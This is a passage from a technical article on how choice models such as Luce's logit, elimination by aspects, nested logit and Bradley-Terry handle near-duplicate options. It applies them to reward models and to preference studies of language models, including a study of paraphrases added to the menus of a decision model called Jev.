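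Xu and colleagues also prove that, in their setup with varying menus, the reversal happens if the popular kind's share of the places on mixed menus (those containing both kinds) is larger than its share of supporters. In their simulation, the popular kind has 60% support, and the language model that writes the candidates produces it 80% of the time. It fills 66% of the places on mixed menus of four, on average, so the reward model learns to score the other kind higher. On mixed menus of two, each kind always fills half the places, so the reward model scores the popular kind higher. A language model that tends to write what people like is therefore more likely to produce misleading menus.

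They tested this with a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote fuller ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators and was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether choosing from pairs or from menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. A reward model trained on 800 pairs agreed with the annotators on about 70% of test pairs. One trained on 800 four-answer menus agreed on fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

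The formula predicts that result. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% equally, so each gets 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30% and leads by 0.25 nats. The evidence is otherwise thin because the paper's results come from one question and simulated annotators, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for other questions.

Training on pairs is enough to protect the usual form of RLHF and direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, but not methods that treat the log-probability of a message as its reward. Xu and colleagues work through an example for one such method, inclusive learning, with 10 messages of the popular kind and a varying number of the unpopular kind. Training on pairs correctly makes each popular message 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. With 10 messages of each kind, the popular kind gets 60% of the total probability, but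 with 100 unpopular messages it gets only 13%. Since a long idea can be worded in more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers.

For menus of three or more, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise choices, with the chosen response beating each of the others, but they warn that this may have its own flaws. On a fixed menu, the conversion doesn't help. In the bus example, the car beats the red bus half the time, when the commuter picks the car, and the red bus beats the car a quarter of the time. This leaves the odds at 2 to 1 and the fitted gap at ln 2. Asking for a complete ranking would work better. Half the rankings would put the car above both buses and half would put it below both, so the car and the red bus would come out even.

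### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different account of choice in 1972. In elimination by aspects, each option is a bundle of features, or aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. The process repeats until one option is left. As a formula,

$$P(i \mid M) = \frac{\sum_{B} w(B)\, P(i \mid M \cap B)}{\sum_{B} w(B)},$$

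where B runs over the groups of options that share some aspect and have at least one member on the menu, and w(B) is the weight of what the group shares. An aspect that every option on the menu has eliminates nothing, so it doesn't affect the result.

For the commuter, let being a bus have a weight of 1 and each colour a weight of $\theta$. To keep the car level with either bus in a pair, its own aspects need a total weight of $1+\theta$. On the full menu, the car's probability is then

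$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1+\theta}{2+3\theta}.$$

If colour hardly matters, $\theta$ is close to 0 and the car's share stays near 1/2. The share is 40% at $\theta = 1$ and approaches Luce's 1/3 as $\theta$ grows, because the features the buses share matter less and less.

The same rule explains why a small bonus can decide one choice and barely affect another. A trip to Rome and the same trip plus one euro differ only in the euro, so the trip with the euro is chosen every time, however small the euro's weight. If Rome and Paris each have a weight of 10 and the euro has a weight of 0.1, adding the euro to Rome raises the probability of choosing Rome over Paris only from 50% to 50.2%.

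To use the model, a researcher must either list the aspects of each option or estimate a weight for every group of options that might share one. Ten options form 1,022 groups that leave at least one option out, and 500 options form more than 10^150. In practice, the researcher has to decide beforehand which groups matter.

Gul and colleagues propose the attribute rule, which is related to Tversky's model but draws only one attribute and then divides that attribute's share of the choices among the options that have it. They apply it to options that partly overlap. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want either of two destinations, and one airline serves both while two others serve one each. Under the attribute rule, the larger airline gets 3/4 of the choices against either rival alone. When all three compete, it gets 1/2, whereas Luce's formula, with strengths fitted to the pairwise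 choices, predicts 3/5. Gul and colleagues show that one can infer the attributes and their values from choices alone, but only with a very rich supply of options and menus, including several options that have just one attribute each.

### Nested logit

The nested logit keeps most of the logit's formula but sorts the options into groups, or nests, whose members have correlated noise. Each nest has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The choice then has two parts, which nest and which option within it:

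$$P(i \mid \text{nest}) = \frac{e^{u_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j/\lambda}}, \qquad P(\text{nest}) \propto \left(\sum_{j} e^{u_j/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda},$$

with both sums over the options in the nest. The correlation between the noise of two options in the same nest is $1-\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the noise is independent and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit.

If we set all three of the commuter's utilities to 0 and put the two buses in a nest, the nest's sum is 2. Raised to the power $\lambda$, it is $2^\lambda$, and the car, in a nest by itself, has 1. Together the buses get

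$$P(\text{red or blue}) = \frac{2^\lambda}{1+2^\lambda}.$$

This is 0.67 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.59 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.50 in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0, where the two buses count as one option. With n identical buses, n replaces the 2. Ten buses would together get 91% at $\lambda = 1$ and 76% at $\lambda = 0.5$, so a moderate correlation still leaves much of the distortion when there are many duplicates.

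The researcher can estimate $\lambda$ from the data but has to specify the nests. This is easy with buses or deliberate paraphrases. It is harder when overlaps are accidental or when an option belongs with several others for different reasons. The cross-nested logit allows an option to be in more than one nest, but the researcher still has to specify the nests. IIA also still holds within each nest. If a nest contains two paraphrases and a third option that is merely similar, the model will underestimate the probability of choosing the third option, just as it did for the car when there were two buses.

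### Probit with correlated noise

A probit model gives the options normally distributed noise, as Thurstone did, but allows any pattern of correlation between them. Let the car and the two buses have equal means and variances, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise of the two buses. The car's probability on the full menu is

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

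The car's probability is 1/3 at $\rho = 0$ and 1/2 at $\rho = 1$, and it rises faster as $\rho$ approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.75 it is 42%, close to the nested logit's 41%, and at 0.9 it is still only 45%. The noise of two paraphrases therefore has to be almost perfectly correlated before the choice model treats them as one option.

Probit doesn't require nests, but the researcher has to estimate a correlation for every pair of options. With 500 options, no realistic study has enough data for that unless the researcher ties the correlations to something observable. The probabilities are also hard to compute for long menus, because each one is an integral over many dimensions, with no equivalent of the formula above. Train writes in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* that researchers use simulation because computers cannot do such integrals.

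A mixture of logits can also produce correlated noise. If half of a population strongly prefers cars and the other half buses, the overall shares will be close to 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each of the two buses, even though each half obeys Luce's formula. Gul and colleagues prove that mixtures of Luce choosers can approximate any random utility model on a finite list. If a language model's answers mix several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, the answers could violate IIA even though each ordering satisfies it.

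### The case for the logit

The bus example shows what happens when researchers apply the logit to options it was not meant for. Daniel McFadden, the economist who did most to bring the model into use, advised in the 1970s using it only for options that people can plausibly see as distinct and weigh independently. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, whether IIA is plausible depends on whether the errors are independent across options. Independence may be a good enough approximation for a list of unrelated outcomes, such as kayaks and poverty rates.

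Within those limits, the logit has advantages. It uses one number per option, so 500 options require 499 estimates once we fix the zero point. Its likelihood has a single peak, which a computer can find quickly. Because the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu, a researcher can combine choices from different menus in one fit and predict choices from untested menus. With correlated noise, these predictions also require knowing how the new options relate to the old ones.

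Luce's formula is also closely tied to the idea that each option has a utility of its own. Suppose we want to rank options so that the higher-ranked of two is always more likely to be picked when each competes against the same third options. Gul and colleagues show that, given enough variety in the options and menus, only Luce's formula guarantees such a ranking. In the example with the train and the three buses, a bus ranks above the train when we compare pairs and below it when we use the full menu. Anyone who gives up IIA for overlapping options also has to give up the claim that one number per option determines its chances on every menu.

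Duplicates don't distort the choice probabilities if every option has the same number of them. Yellott imagines someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk, and then among k identical cups of each. The total probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same, and under Luce's formula it does, because k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Yellott proved that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. A researcher who writes three paraphrases of every outcome therefore risks less distortion on long menus than one who writes three for some outcomes and one for the rest.

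### What pairs can test

IIA is a claim about the same two options on different menus. A study that only asks about pairs cannot test IIA, because any two options appear together on only one menu. Its data can test whether the log-odds are additive, meaning that the log-odds of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C, but not whether adding a third option to the menu would change any of them. Asking about pairs also prevents similar options from splitting each other's share of the choices. The commuter chooses evenly between the car and either bus, and between the two buses, so a Bradley-Terry fit to those choices correctly gives all three the same utility.

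The assumption about similar options is still present, in the noise. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, show that for pairs the logit, the nested logit, the probit with or without correlations, and elimination by aspects are all special cases of one formula:

$$P(i \succ j) = F\left(\frac{u(i)-u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right).$$

Here F is an increasing function and d is a distance that measures how different the two options are. When the options are more alike, d is smaller, and the same gap in utility makes the higher-utility option more likely to be chosen. Bradley-Terry uses the same distance for every pair, so it assumes that two wordings of the kayak option differ as much as a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

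## What happens when a paraphrase joins the menu

In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju directly tested whether two paraphrases split one share of the choices or each get a full share. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, they added paraphrases and other options to the menus of a commercial system called Jev.

Jev is a decision model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. Its maker, TypeSafe AI, released it in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page. There is little outside evidence about Jev, and *JevVibe* (2026), which uses the model to classify security flaws in code, reports that there is no known independent, peer-reviewed evaluation of it.

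Rajput and colleagues work at AltSlate Labs, and their paper mentions no tie to TypeSafe. Their 299,463 calls to Jev cost $6.79, so they had little need for a sponsor. Before the first measurement, they registered their hypotheses and decision rules and fixed the materials and analysis code. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the design, the code and the drafting, and a separate Claude reviewer recomputed the main numbers from the raw responses. That check should catch arithmetic errors but is less likely to catch a flaw in the design.

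### Five kinds of added option

The tasks have right answers. Jev had to identify which of 77 requests a bank customer was making (1,000 messages from a dataset called BANKING77), which of 150 requests a user was making of an assistant (1,000 from CLINC150), or which of four topics a news story covered (500 from AG News, as a control). For each text, Rajput and colleagues paired the right answer with a rival, the wrong answer to which Jev had given the highest probability in a preliminary run. They then added a third option of one of five kinds:

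- a label from an unrelated subject, such as a news topic for a banking message
- a random label from the same dataset
- the label most similar to the right answer
- the label most similar to the rival
- a paraphrase of the rival

They ran every menu in every order. The main analysis uses the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which Jev had given the right answer and the rival at least 5% each.

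Jev doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same call, so noise alone can make two menus appear to differ. Suppose that adding an option shifts the log-odds between the right answer and the rival by 0.30 nats, and that the noise in the measured shift has a standard deviation of 0.16. The square of the measured shift then averages 0.090 + 0.026 = 0.116, and taking the square root gives an estimated shift of 0.34. If the added option had no effect, the same calculation would still give 0.16.

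Rajput and colleagues therefore ran each menu twice and calculated

$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the measured shift, and $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the two runs of the three-option menu and of the two-option menu. A difference between two runs contains the noise of both, so its square averages twice the noise variance of a single run. Halving the sum gives the noise variance of the shift. In the example, subtracting it leaves 0.090, and the square root is the true shift of 0.30.

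### Two theories, opposite predictions

Luce's rule and elimination by aspects give different predictions for the paraphrase, as they do for the second bus. Under Luce's rule, part of the paraphrase's share comes from the right answer, while under elimination by aspects all of it comes from the rival answer that it rewords. The table applies both rules to Jev's average probabilities on the 547 banking and assistant texts in the main paraphrase analysis, assuming that the rival's two wordings are equally strong.

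| | Right answer | Rival, original wording | Rival, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, menu of two | 65.6% | 34.4% | not listed |
| Luce's prediction for three | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects, prediction for three | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev, menu of three | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right answer lost 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 17 that Luce's rule predicts, so listing the rival twice added almost nothing to the rival's total share. On average, the paraphrase got 12.4 of the pair's 36.0 points, about a third, but it scored higher than the original wording in 25% of the texts.

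How close Jev comes to either theory depends on the measure. The right answer's lead over the rival's original wording grew by 0.37 nats, about half of the 0.69 nats (ln 2) that elimination by aspects predicts. Its lead over the two wordings combined fell by 0.11 nats, compared with the 0.69 that Luce's rule predicts. On this second measure, Jev is 84% of the way from Luce's rule to elimination by aspects. Under the rules Rajput and colleagues had registered, the result counts as "intermediate".

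Adding the paraphrase still distorts the utilities a researcher would fit to these menus. A logit fitted to the average shares puts the right answer 0.65 nats above the rival on the two-option menu, but 1.00 nats above the same wording of the rival on the three-option menu. It also puts the rival's two wordings 0.64 nats apart, although they mean the same thing.

Some of the gap between the wordings probably comes from the design. Rajput and colleagues chose each rival because its original wording had scored well in the preliminary run, so they tended to select wordings that Jev favoured. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and nobody selected them for their scores. We would therefore expect the paraphrases to do somewhat worse on average even if Jev had no general preference for the datasets' own labels. The shares in the table also come from menus that list the paraphrase last, and position affected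 Jev's choices.

### Other options and the first position

Every kind of added option shifted the log-odds between the right answer and the rival by more than the noise. On the two main datasets, where the noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.23 nats for the unrelated label, 0.24 to 0.32 for similar labels, and 0.43 to 0.52 for the paraphrase. The unrelated label had this effect even though it received at most 0.1% of the probability, which neither Luce's rule nor elimination by aspects can explain.

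Those figures leave out direction. On average, adding a label similar to the rival moved the odds 0.10 nats towards the right answer. Psychologists call this a similarity effect, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles. The same effect should have moved the odds away from the right answer when the added label resembled it, but the average shift was 0.01 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

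These averages again come from menus with the added option last. When that option came first, the shift towards the right answer rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats for a label similar to the rival, and from 0.36 to 0.57 nats for the paraphrase. For the unrelated and random labels, the average shift stayed small in every position. An experimenter who always puts the paraphrase last will therefore underestimate its effect.

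The effect on Jev's top choice was smaller. Over all the banking messages, adding the paraphrase changed the top choice 15% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for adding a different option and 1% for repeating an identical call. Some of the changes after adding the paraphrase may only be switches from one wording of the rival to the other.

One possible explanation is that Jev responds to the options' names rather than their meanings. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that Jev and two similar open models can follow an option's name even when its definition says something else. Rajput and colleagues tested this explanation on 200 texts by giving the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving the label into the description. A label similar to the rival had at least as large an effect as before, so the names alone don't explain the effect.

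### Longer menus

The shift kept growing as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the menu. When they added unrelated labels, the typical shift between the right answer and the rival was 0.26 nats on a menu of four, 0.68 on a menu of 32 and 1.02 on a menu of 255. When they added labels from the same dataset, the shift reached 0.80 before those labels ran out. A shift of one nat can lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%.

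Long lists of unrelated labels also shifted the odds toward the wrong answer. On the menu of 255, the shift averaged 0.31 nats and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%, although the unrelated labels together took only 6.8% of the probability.

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) repeated the test of IIA on Laya, a small open model with the same kind of input and output as Jev. For each text, they fixed one rival to the right answer and added the other options one at a time. In the released version of Laya, the gap between the right answer and the rival grew by 0.24 to 0.54 nats each time the menu doubled. In a version they had trained further, it grew by 0.80 to 2.07 nats.

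Those figures describe Laya's internal scores, which it divides by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. The further-trained version always divides by 5, so its shifts shrink to between 0.16 and 0.41 nats in the probabilities the user sees. In the released version, the divisor depends on the length of the menu. It is 1.91 for two options and 0.5 for more than ten, so an internal gap of 2 would appear as 1.05 nats on a menu of two and 4 nats on a menu of twelve. The released model's probabilities would therefore violate IIA even if its internal scores never changed.

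Both studies find that IIA fails, but Laya shifted towards the right answer, whereas long lists of unrelated labels shifted Jev away from it. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R had predicted that the released version of Laya would shift in the opposite direction. They did not control how similar the added options were or test a paraphrase, and they used synthetic texts that another language model had written and labelled. Their study supports the general finding about menus but not the particular split between two wordings.

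They compared pairs with full menus and found that, in Laya, pairs predict how often the model picks the right answer much better than they predict its probabilities. This is useful for anyone who infers utilities from pairs. They put the right answer against each rival separately and predicted that it would win the full menu if it won every pair. The accuracy this predicted was within 4.7 percentage points of the accuracy on the full menu. But when they used the pairs to predict the right answer's probability, they missed by 9 to 23 points on average.

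### Why the architecture matters

A model can score each option separately, using only the text and that option. If it then converts the scores to shares with Luce's formula, it must satisfy IIA, and it must also give a paraphrase a share of its own. A model can also process the whole menu before scoring any option. Each score can then depend on every option, so the architecture doesn't guarantee IIA.

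Rajput and colleagues ran one model of each type on the same contested texts. Kev-4B scores each option alone. The other system is a readout from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model. The researchers listed all the options in its prompt and read off the probability it assigned to the words of each option's name.

| | Kev-4B (each option alone) | Jev | Prompt readout (all options) |
|---|---|---|---|
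| Typical shift from one added option, main datasets | 0.01 to 0.03 nats | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| Average change in the right answer's lead over the original wording, after adding a paraphrase | +0.005 nats | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Average change in its lead over both wordings combined | −0.56 nats | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with two options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

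Kev-4B behaves almost exactly as Luce's rule predicts. Adding the paraphrase barely changed the odds between the right answer and the original wording, but it lowered the probability of both. The right answer's lead over the two wordings combined was 0.56 nats smaller than its lead over the original alone. A paraphrase as strong as the original would have reduced the lead by 0.69 nats, which suggests that the paraphrase was typically about three quarters as strong.

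After a paraphrase joined the menu, the prompt readout's log-odds between the right answer and the original wording shifted by close to zero on average, which is consistent with IIA. But one added option typically moved those log-odds by about a nat, so large shifts in opposite directions must have cancelled. Testing IIA therefore requires checking individual menus as well as the mean.

Scoring an option by the probability of its words also has an older problem, which Holtzman and colleagues described in 2021 as surface form competition. Strings with the same meaning compete for probability. If the correct answer is that a room contains a sofa, the model may split its probability between "sofa" and "couch" and rank "chair" above both. Asking for a letter avoids this competition, but the model still reads every option, so a paraphrase on the menu can still affect its answer.

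Jev falls between the two baselines, and TypeSafe has not published how it works. Rajput and colleagues infer that it reads the options together, because options with almost no probability still change the odds, but they did not test this directly. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) adds that, for long menus, Jev scores the options independently before making an explicit choice, by a method TypeSafe has not disclosed.

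Jev shifts more when the paraphrase comes first, which could be because it works like the open models in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026). Those models read from left to right, so their internal representation of each option can't reflect any text after it. They score an option by combining that representation with a second one from the end of the prompt, where the model has read everything. A paraphrase at the end of the menu can therefore affect the other options' scores only through the second representation, while one at the start can also affect the representations of the options themselves.

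Removing order effects doesn't restore independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Jeva* (2026) describes a model that represents each option separately and then combines the options symmetrically, so their order doesn't affect its choices. The combination step still lets the other options on the menu reverse the model's preference between two options. The model is designed this way so that its choices respond to context. Balancing the order of options across trials likewise removes the effect of position but not the effect of the other options.

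IIA is also not always worth having. With 255 mostly unrelated options, Kev-4B's accuracy on the contested texts fell by 17 points and Jev's by 10. When a model scores options separately, each new option is another chance for it to score a wrong answer too highly. A model that reads the whole menu can compare the options, which seems to help it identify the right one.

### One yes/no question per option

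Rajput and colleagues tested a way to make Jev's scores independent of the menu. They asked a separate yes/no question about each option and compared the probabilities of "yes". With this method, adding a paraphrase or lengthening the list to 128 options changed the log ratio of two such probabilities by less than 0.02 nats.

The questions can share one call because Jev treats them separately, so only a question's own menu affects its answer. In another experiment, adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to a call changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.06 percentage points.

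Taking the option with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from a menu of the same options. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for the yes/no questions and 84.9% for the menu. Ties explain little of this gap, since they occurred in only 3.9% of calls. The more likely reason is that Jev can answer "yes" to two similar labels, whereas a menu makes it compare them.

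A study of preferences has no right answers, so asking about each option separately can't make it less accurate, but it could lose fine distinctions, as the separate ratings of cover letters did. With separate questions, two wordings of one outcome can receive the same high score, as a utility should allow. But if the researcher then converts the scores to shares of a total, the outcome with two wordings gets two shares, as with Kev-4B.

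### Choices without a right answer

Jev's treatment of paraphrases may not carry over to choices about values. TypeSafe trained Jev to make decisions and attach accurate probabilities to them, which may be why the right answer kept its share. When a general-purpose model chooses between a kayak and a horse, there is no right answer. Rajput and colleagues also paraphrased only the wrong answer, so their results don't show what happens when the model's favourite option appears twice. They tested only one version of one system, and they used short labels, whereas the options in most utility studies are full sentences.

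Buchanan and Foster come closer to testing preferences, because the twelve language models in their study choose between investment portfolios with no correct answer. Each portfolio is described by an expected return and a standard deviation. In one experiment, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. This should not affect the choice between the original two, but it shifted the odds between them in every model. An index summarizes the shifts. It equals 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the shift grows. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.122 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which correspond to shifts of roughly 2.7 and 0.16 nats.

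Llama's shifts are small in nats because all its preferences are weak in nats, so its high score does not mean that its preferences are more stable. Buchanan and Foster estimate that an extra percentage point of expected return moves the log-odds by about 1.5 nats in Gemma 4 but by only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. The useless third portfolio therefore had an effect equivalent to about 2 percentage points of return in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. Buchanan and Foster estimated the scores of the GPT and Claude models from repeated samples. Unlike the Jev study, the index does not subtract sampling noise, so some of the apparent shift in those models may be noise.

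The strength of these preferences changed more than their order. Buchanan and Foster report that adding the third portfolio leaves the ranking of the other two fairly stable, except where the model was already close to indifferent between them. This matches the results for Jev and Laya, where menus affected probabilities more than top choices. These findings are reassuring for researchers who only want a ranking, but less so for those who interpret the size of the gaps between options.

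Buchanan and Foster also listed the same portfolio under both A and B. In nine of the twelve models, one label received more than 95% of the probability on average. A model can therefore divide probability very unevenly between exact duplicates in any one order.

A near-duplicate can also help the option it resembles. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two, but not the other, makes the one it is clearly worse than more popular. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found this when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. GPT-4 also showed a strong compromise effect, in which adding an extreme third candidate makes the original candidate who is now in the middle more popular. In a simulation of drivers, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025)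 added an inferior road that few drivers took, and the road that was better than it in every respect gained traffic.

The attraction effect is not consistent across models. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) added such a decoy to a choice between two options. GPT-4o chose the target 15% of the time without the decoy and 38% with it, but GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 34% to 14%.

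Suppose a menu offers a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, and a researcher adds a second trip to Rome. If the new option is a paraphrase of the first Rome trip, the two may split the choices that the original received alone. If it is the same trip with one euro less to spend, it may make the original more or less attractive, depending on the model. A researcher who fits a logit to the longer menu would record either effect as a change in the value of Rome.

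## How near-duplicates distort utilities fitted from pairs

When researchers ask only about pairs, two wordings of one outcome can't split its share of the choices. But the researchers still have to combine the answers into one utility per option, and near-duplicates can distort that step even when every recorded probability is exact.

### When a clone does no harm

Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula is correct for a language model and we have enough answers to know the probability for every pair. A clone is an option with the same probability as an existing option of being chosen over any third option. If we add a clone of the kayak to a list with the apartment, the horse and the kayak, utilities of 3.1 for the apartment, 0.2 for the horse, and 0 for both the kayak and its clone reproduce all six pairwise probabilities exactly. The gaps between the original three utilities don't change.

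Adding the clone can change only the zero point and the scale of the utilities, and neither change affects a predicted choice. If we make the utilities sum to zero, the clone raises all of them by about 0.3 nats, just as adding the asteroid raised them by about 2. If we also divide by the standard deviation, as one might before comparing models, the gap between the apartment and the kayak grows from 2.19 to 2.36 units, because the second kayak lowers the standard deviation.

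Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that for a single chooser who follows the formula, the fitted utilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons per pair grows. Extra wordings then only add data. With few answers, a clone can still have a small effect, because many fits include a penalty that pulls large utilities towards zero and applies to each wording separately.

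Clones and near-duplicates cause larger errors when the formula does not describe the chooser accurately. The noise in two similar options may be correlated, or the choices may come from more than one ordering.

### A trifle that decides the choice

Suppose a model picks a trip to Rome plus one euro over the same trip without the euro 95% of the time, Rome over a trip to Paris 50% of the time, and Rome plus a euro over Paris 52% of the time. These invented numbers follow the pattern that elimination by aspects predicts for a small bonus.

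No set of Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce these three numbers. The 95% preference for Rome plus a euro over Rome implies a gap of 2.94 nats, and the even split between Rome and Paris implies a gap of 0. Rome plus a euro should therefore lead Paris by 2.94 nats and win 95% of the time, but the observed 52% implies a lead of only 0.08 nats. The best fit is a compromise, with utilities of about +0.70 for Rome plus a euro, −0.67 for Rome and −0.03 for Paris.

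| Pair | Observed | Bradley-Terry fit | Thurstone with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome plus a euro over Rome | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Rome over Paris | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Rome plus a euro over Paris | 52% | 67% | 52% |

The fit gets all three pairs wrong. It puts Rome 0.64 nats below Paris, although the model is indifferent between them, and it makes the euro worth 1.36 nats, more than twice that difference.

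The last column comes from a Thurstone model that allows the noise in two options to be correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the difference between the two values is

$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

With unit variances, the variance of the difference in utility between two options is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. For Rome and Paris we can set $\rho$ to 0, so the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41. If a euro is worth 0.071, adding it to Rome shifts the difference by 0.071/1.41 = 0.05 standard deviations, and Rome with the euro beats Paris 52% of the time. Whatever makes a trip to Rome attractive on one occasion applies to both Rome options, so their correlation should be close to 1. A correlation slightly above 0.999 reduces the standard deviation to 0.043. The same 0.071 is then 1.65 standard deviations, so Rome with the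 euro beats Rome alone 95% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to wording effects. Suppose a model values "You receive a kayak" 0.071 higher than "Someone gives you a kayak" only because of the phrasing. If the noise in the two options is almost perfectly correlated, a direct comparison will split 95 to 5, which looks like a strong preference. When each wording is compared with a horse, their win rates will differ by about two percentage points. A lopsided result between paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of a large wording effect until we know how both wordings fare against other options.

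Noise in each option is only a loose description of how language models choose. When a model answers with one letter, the random draw is between letters and happens after the model has processed both options. The pattern could still arise if the model gives the letters very different scores whenever one option is visibly the other plus something good. A researcher who sees only the choices can't distinguish this from correlated noise.

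#### Separate variances are not enough

Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for every option but assume that the values of any two options are independent. For the three trips, separate variances are enough to reproduce the observed choices. The fit can give both Rome options tiny variances and Paris a large one, so that the euro determines the choice between the Rome options but barely affects any comparison with Paris. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model's valuation of Paris is erratic.

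Separate variances can accommodate one group of near-duplicates, but not two groups that are compared with each other. If the list also includes Paris plus a euro, which is chosen over plain Paris 95% of the time, the Paris options need tiny variances too. Under independence, the variance of a Rome–Paris difference is the sum of one Rome variance and one Paris variance, so it must also be tiny. If the cities are equally attractive, the fit then has to predict that Rome plus a euro is chosen over plain Paris 95% of the time.

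#### Short and long lists

The size of the distortion depends on how many other options are on the list. Suppose the list has 35 other trips instead of just Paris, all as attractive as Rome, and we ask about every pair equally often. Relative to the other trips, the Bradley-Terry fit puts Rome plus a euro at about +0.13 nats and Rome at −0.05. The values that correctly predict choices against those trips are +0.08 and 0, so the errors are small. But the fit still predicts that Rome plus a euro beats Rome only 54% of the time, far below the observed 95%.

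One pair of near-duplicates in a long list of distinct outcomes therefore does little to distort the utilities of the other outcomes. Near-duplicates can distort them more when the list is short or consists largely of different amounts of the same things.

### Average win rates

The second problem arises even without correlated noise, because an option's fitted utility depends on which other options it is compared with, and the researcher chooses those by writing the list.

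An option's average win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its opponents. For a list of m options, Procaccia and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AWR}(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} P(i \succ j),$$

where P is the observed share of choices, and the sum includes a comparison of the option with itself that counts as an even split. Suppose the study has a balanced design, in which every pair appears equally often. Raising an option's utility slightly makes its observed wins more probable under the fit and its observed losses less probable. For each opponent, the net effect on the log-likelihood is proportional to the observed win rate minus the predicted one. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero over all the opponents.

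A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each option's average win rate, even if its prediction for every pair is wrong. In the example, Rome plus a euro wins 95% of its comparisons with one option and 52% with the other, an average of 73.5%. The fitted rates are 80% and 67%, which have the same average.

Theorem 2.3 in Procaccia and colleagues states this for fits with a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\text{AWR}(i) = \lambda u_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

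Every option is compared against the same list, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of $u_i$ for each one. The fitted utilities therefore rank the options in the order of their average win rates.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and note that several others, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it. They also link it to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks a candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. In their version, an option's score is its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the source of the comparisons. If that source contains one outcome many times, the score mostly reflects how the option does against that outcome.

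When the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, this dependence is harmless, because a stronger option wins more often against any set of opponents. When the formula is wrong, one option may do better against some opponents and another option against others. Which of the two ranks higher can then depend on which other options are on the list.

### One paraphrase reverses a ranking

Imagine a model that chooses among three outcomes by following one of three orderings. It follows B, A, C (best to worst) 60% of the time, A, C, B 30% of the time, and C, B, A 10% of the time. From these shares we can calculate every pairwise probability:

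- B beats A 70% of the time, under the first and third orderings.
- A beats C 90% of the time, under the first and second.
- B beats C 60% of the time, under the first alone.

We now add a paraphrase of C that the model treats exactly like the original, choosing each half the time when the two are paired. The table leaves out each option's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

| Option | Average win rate, one wording of C | Fitted utility | Average win rate, two wordings of C | Fitted utility |
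|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.29 | 70% | +0.67 |
| B | 65% | +0.44 | 63% | +0.44 |
| C (each wording) | 25% | −0.73 | 33% | −0.55 |

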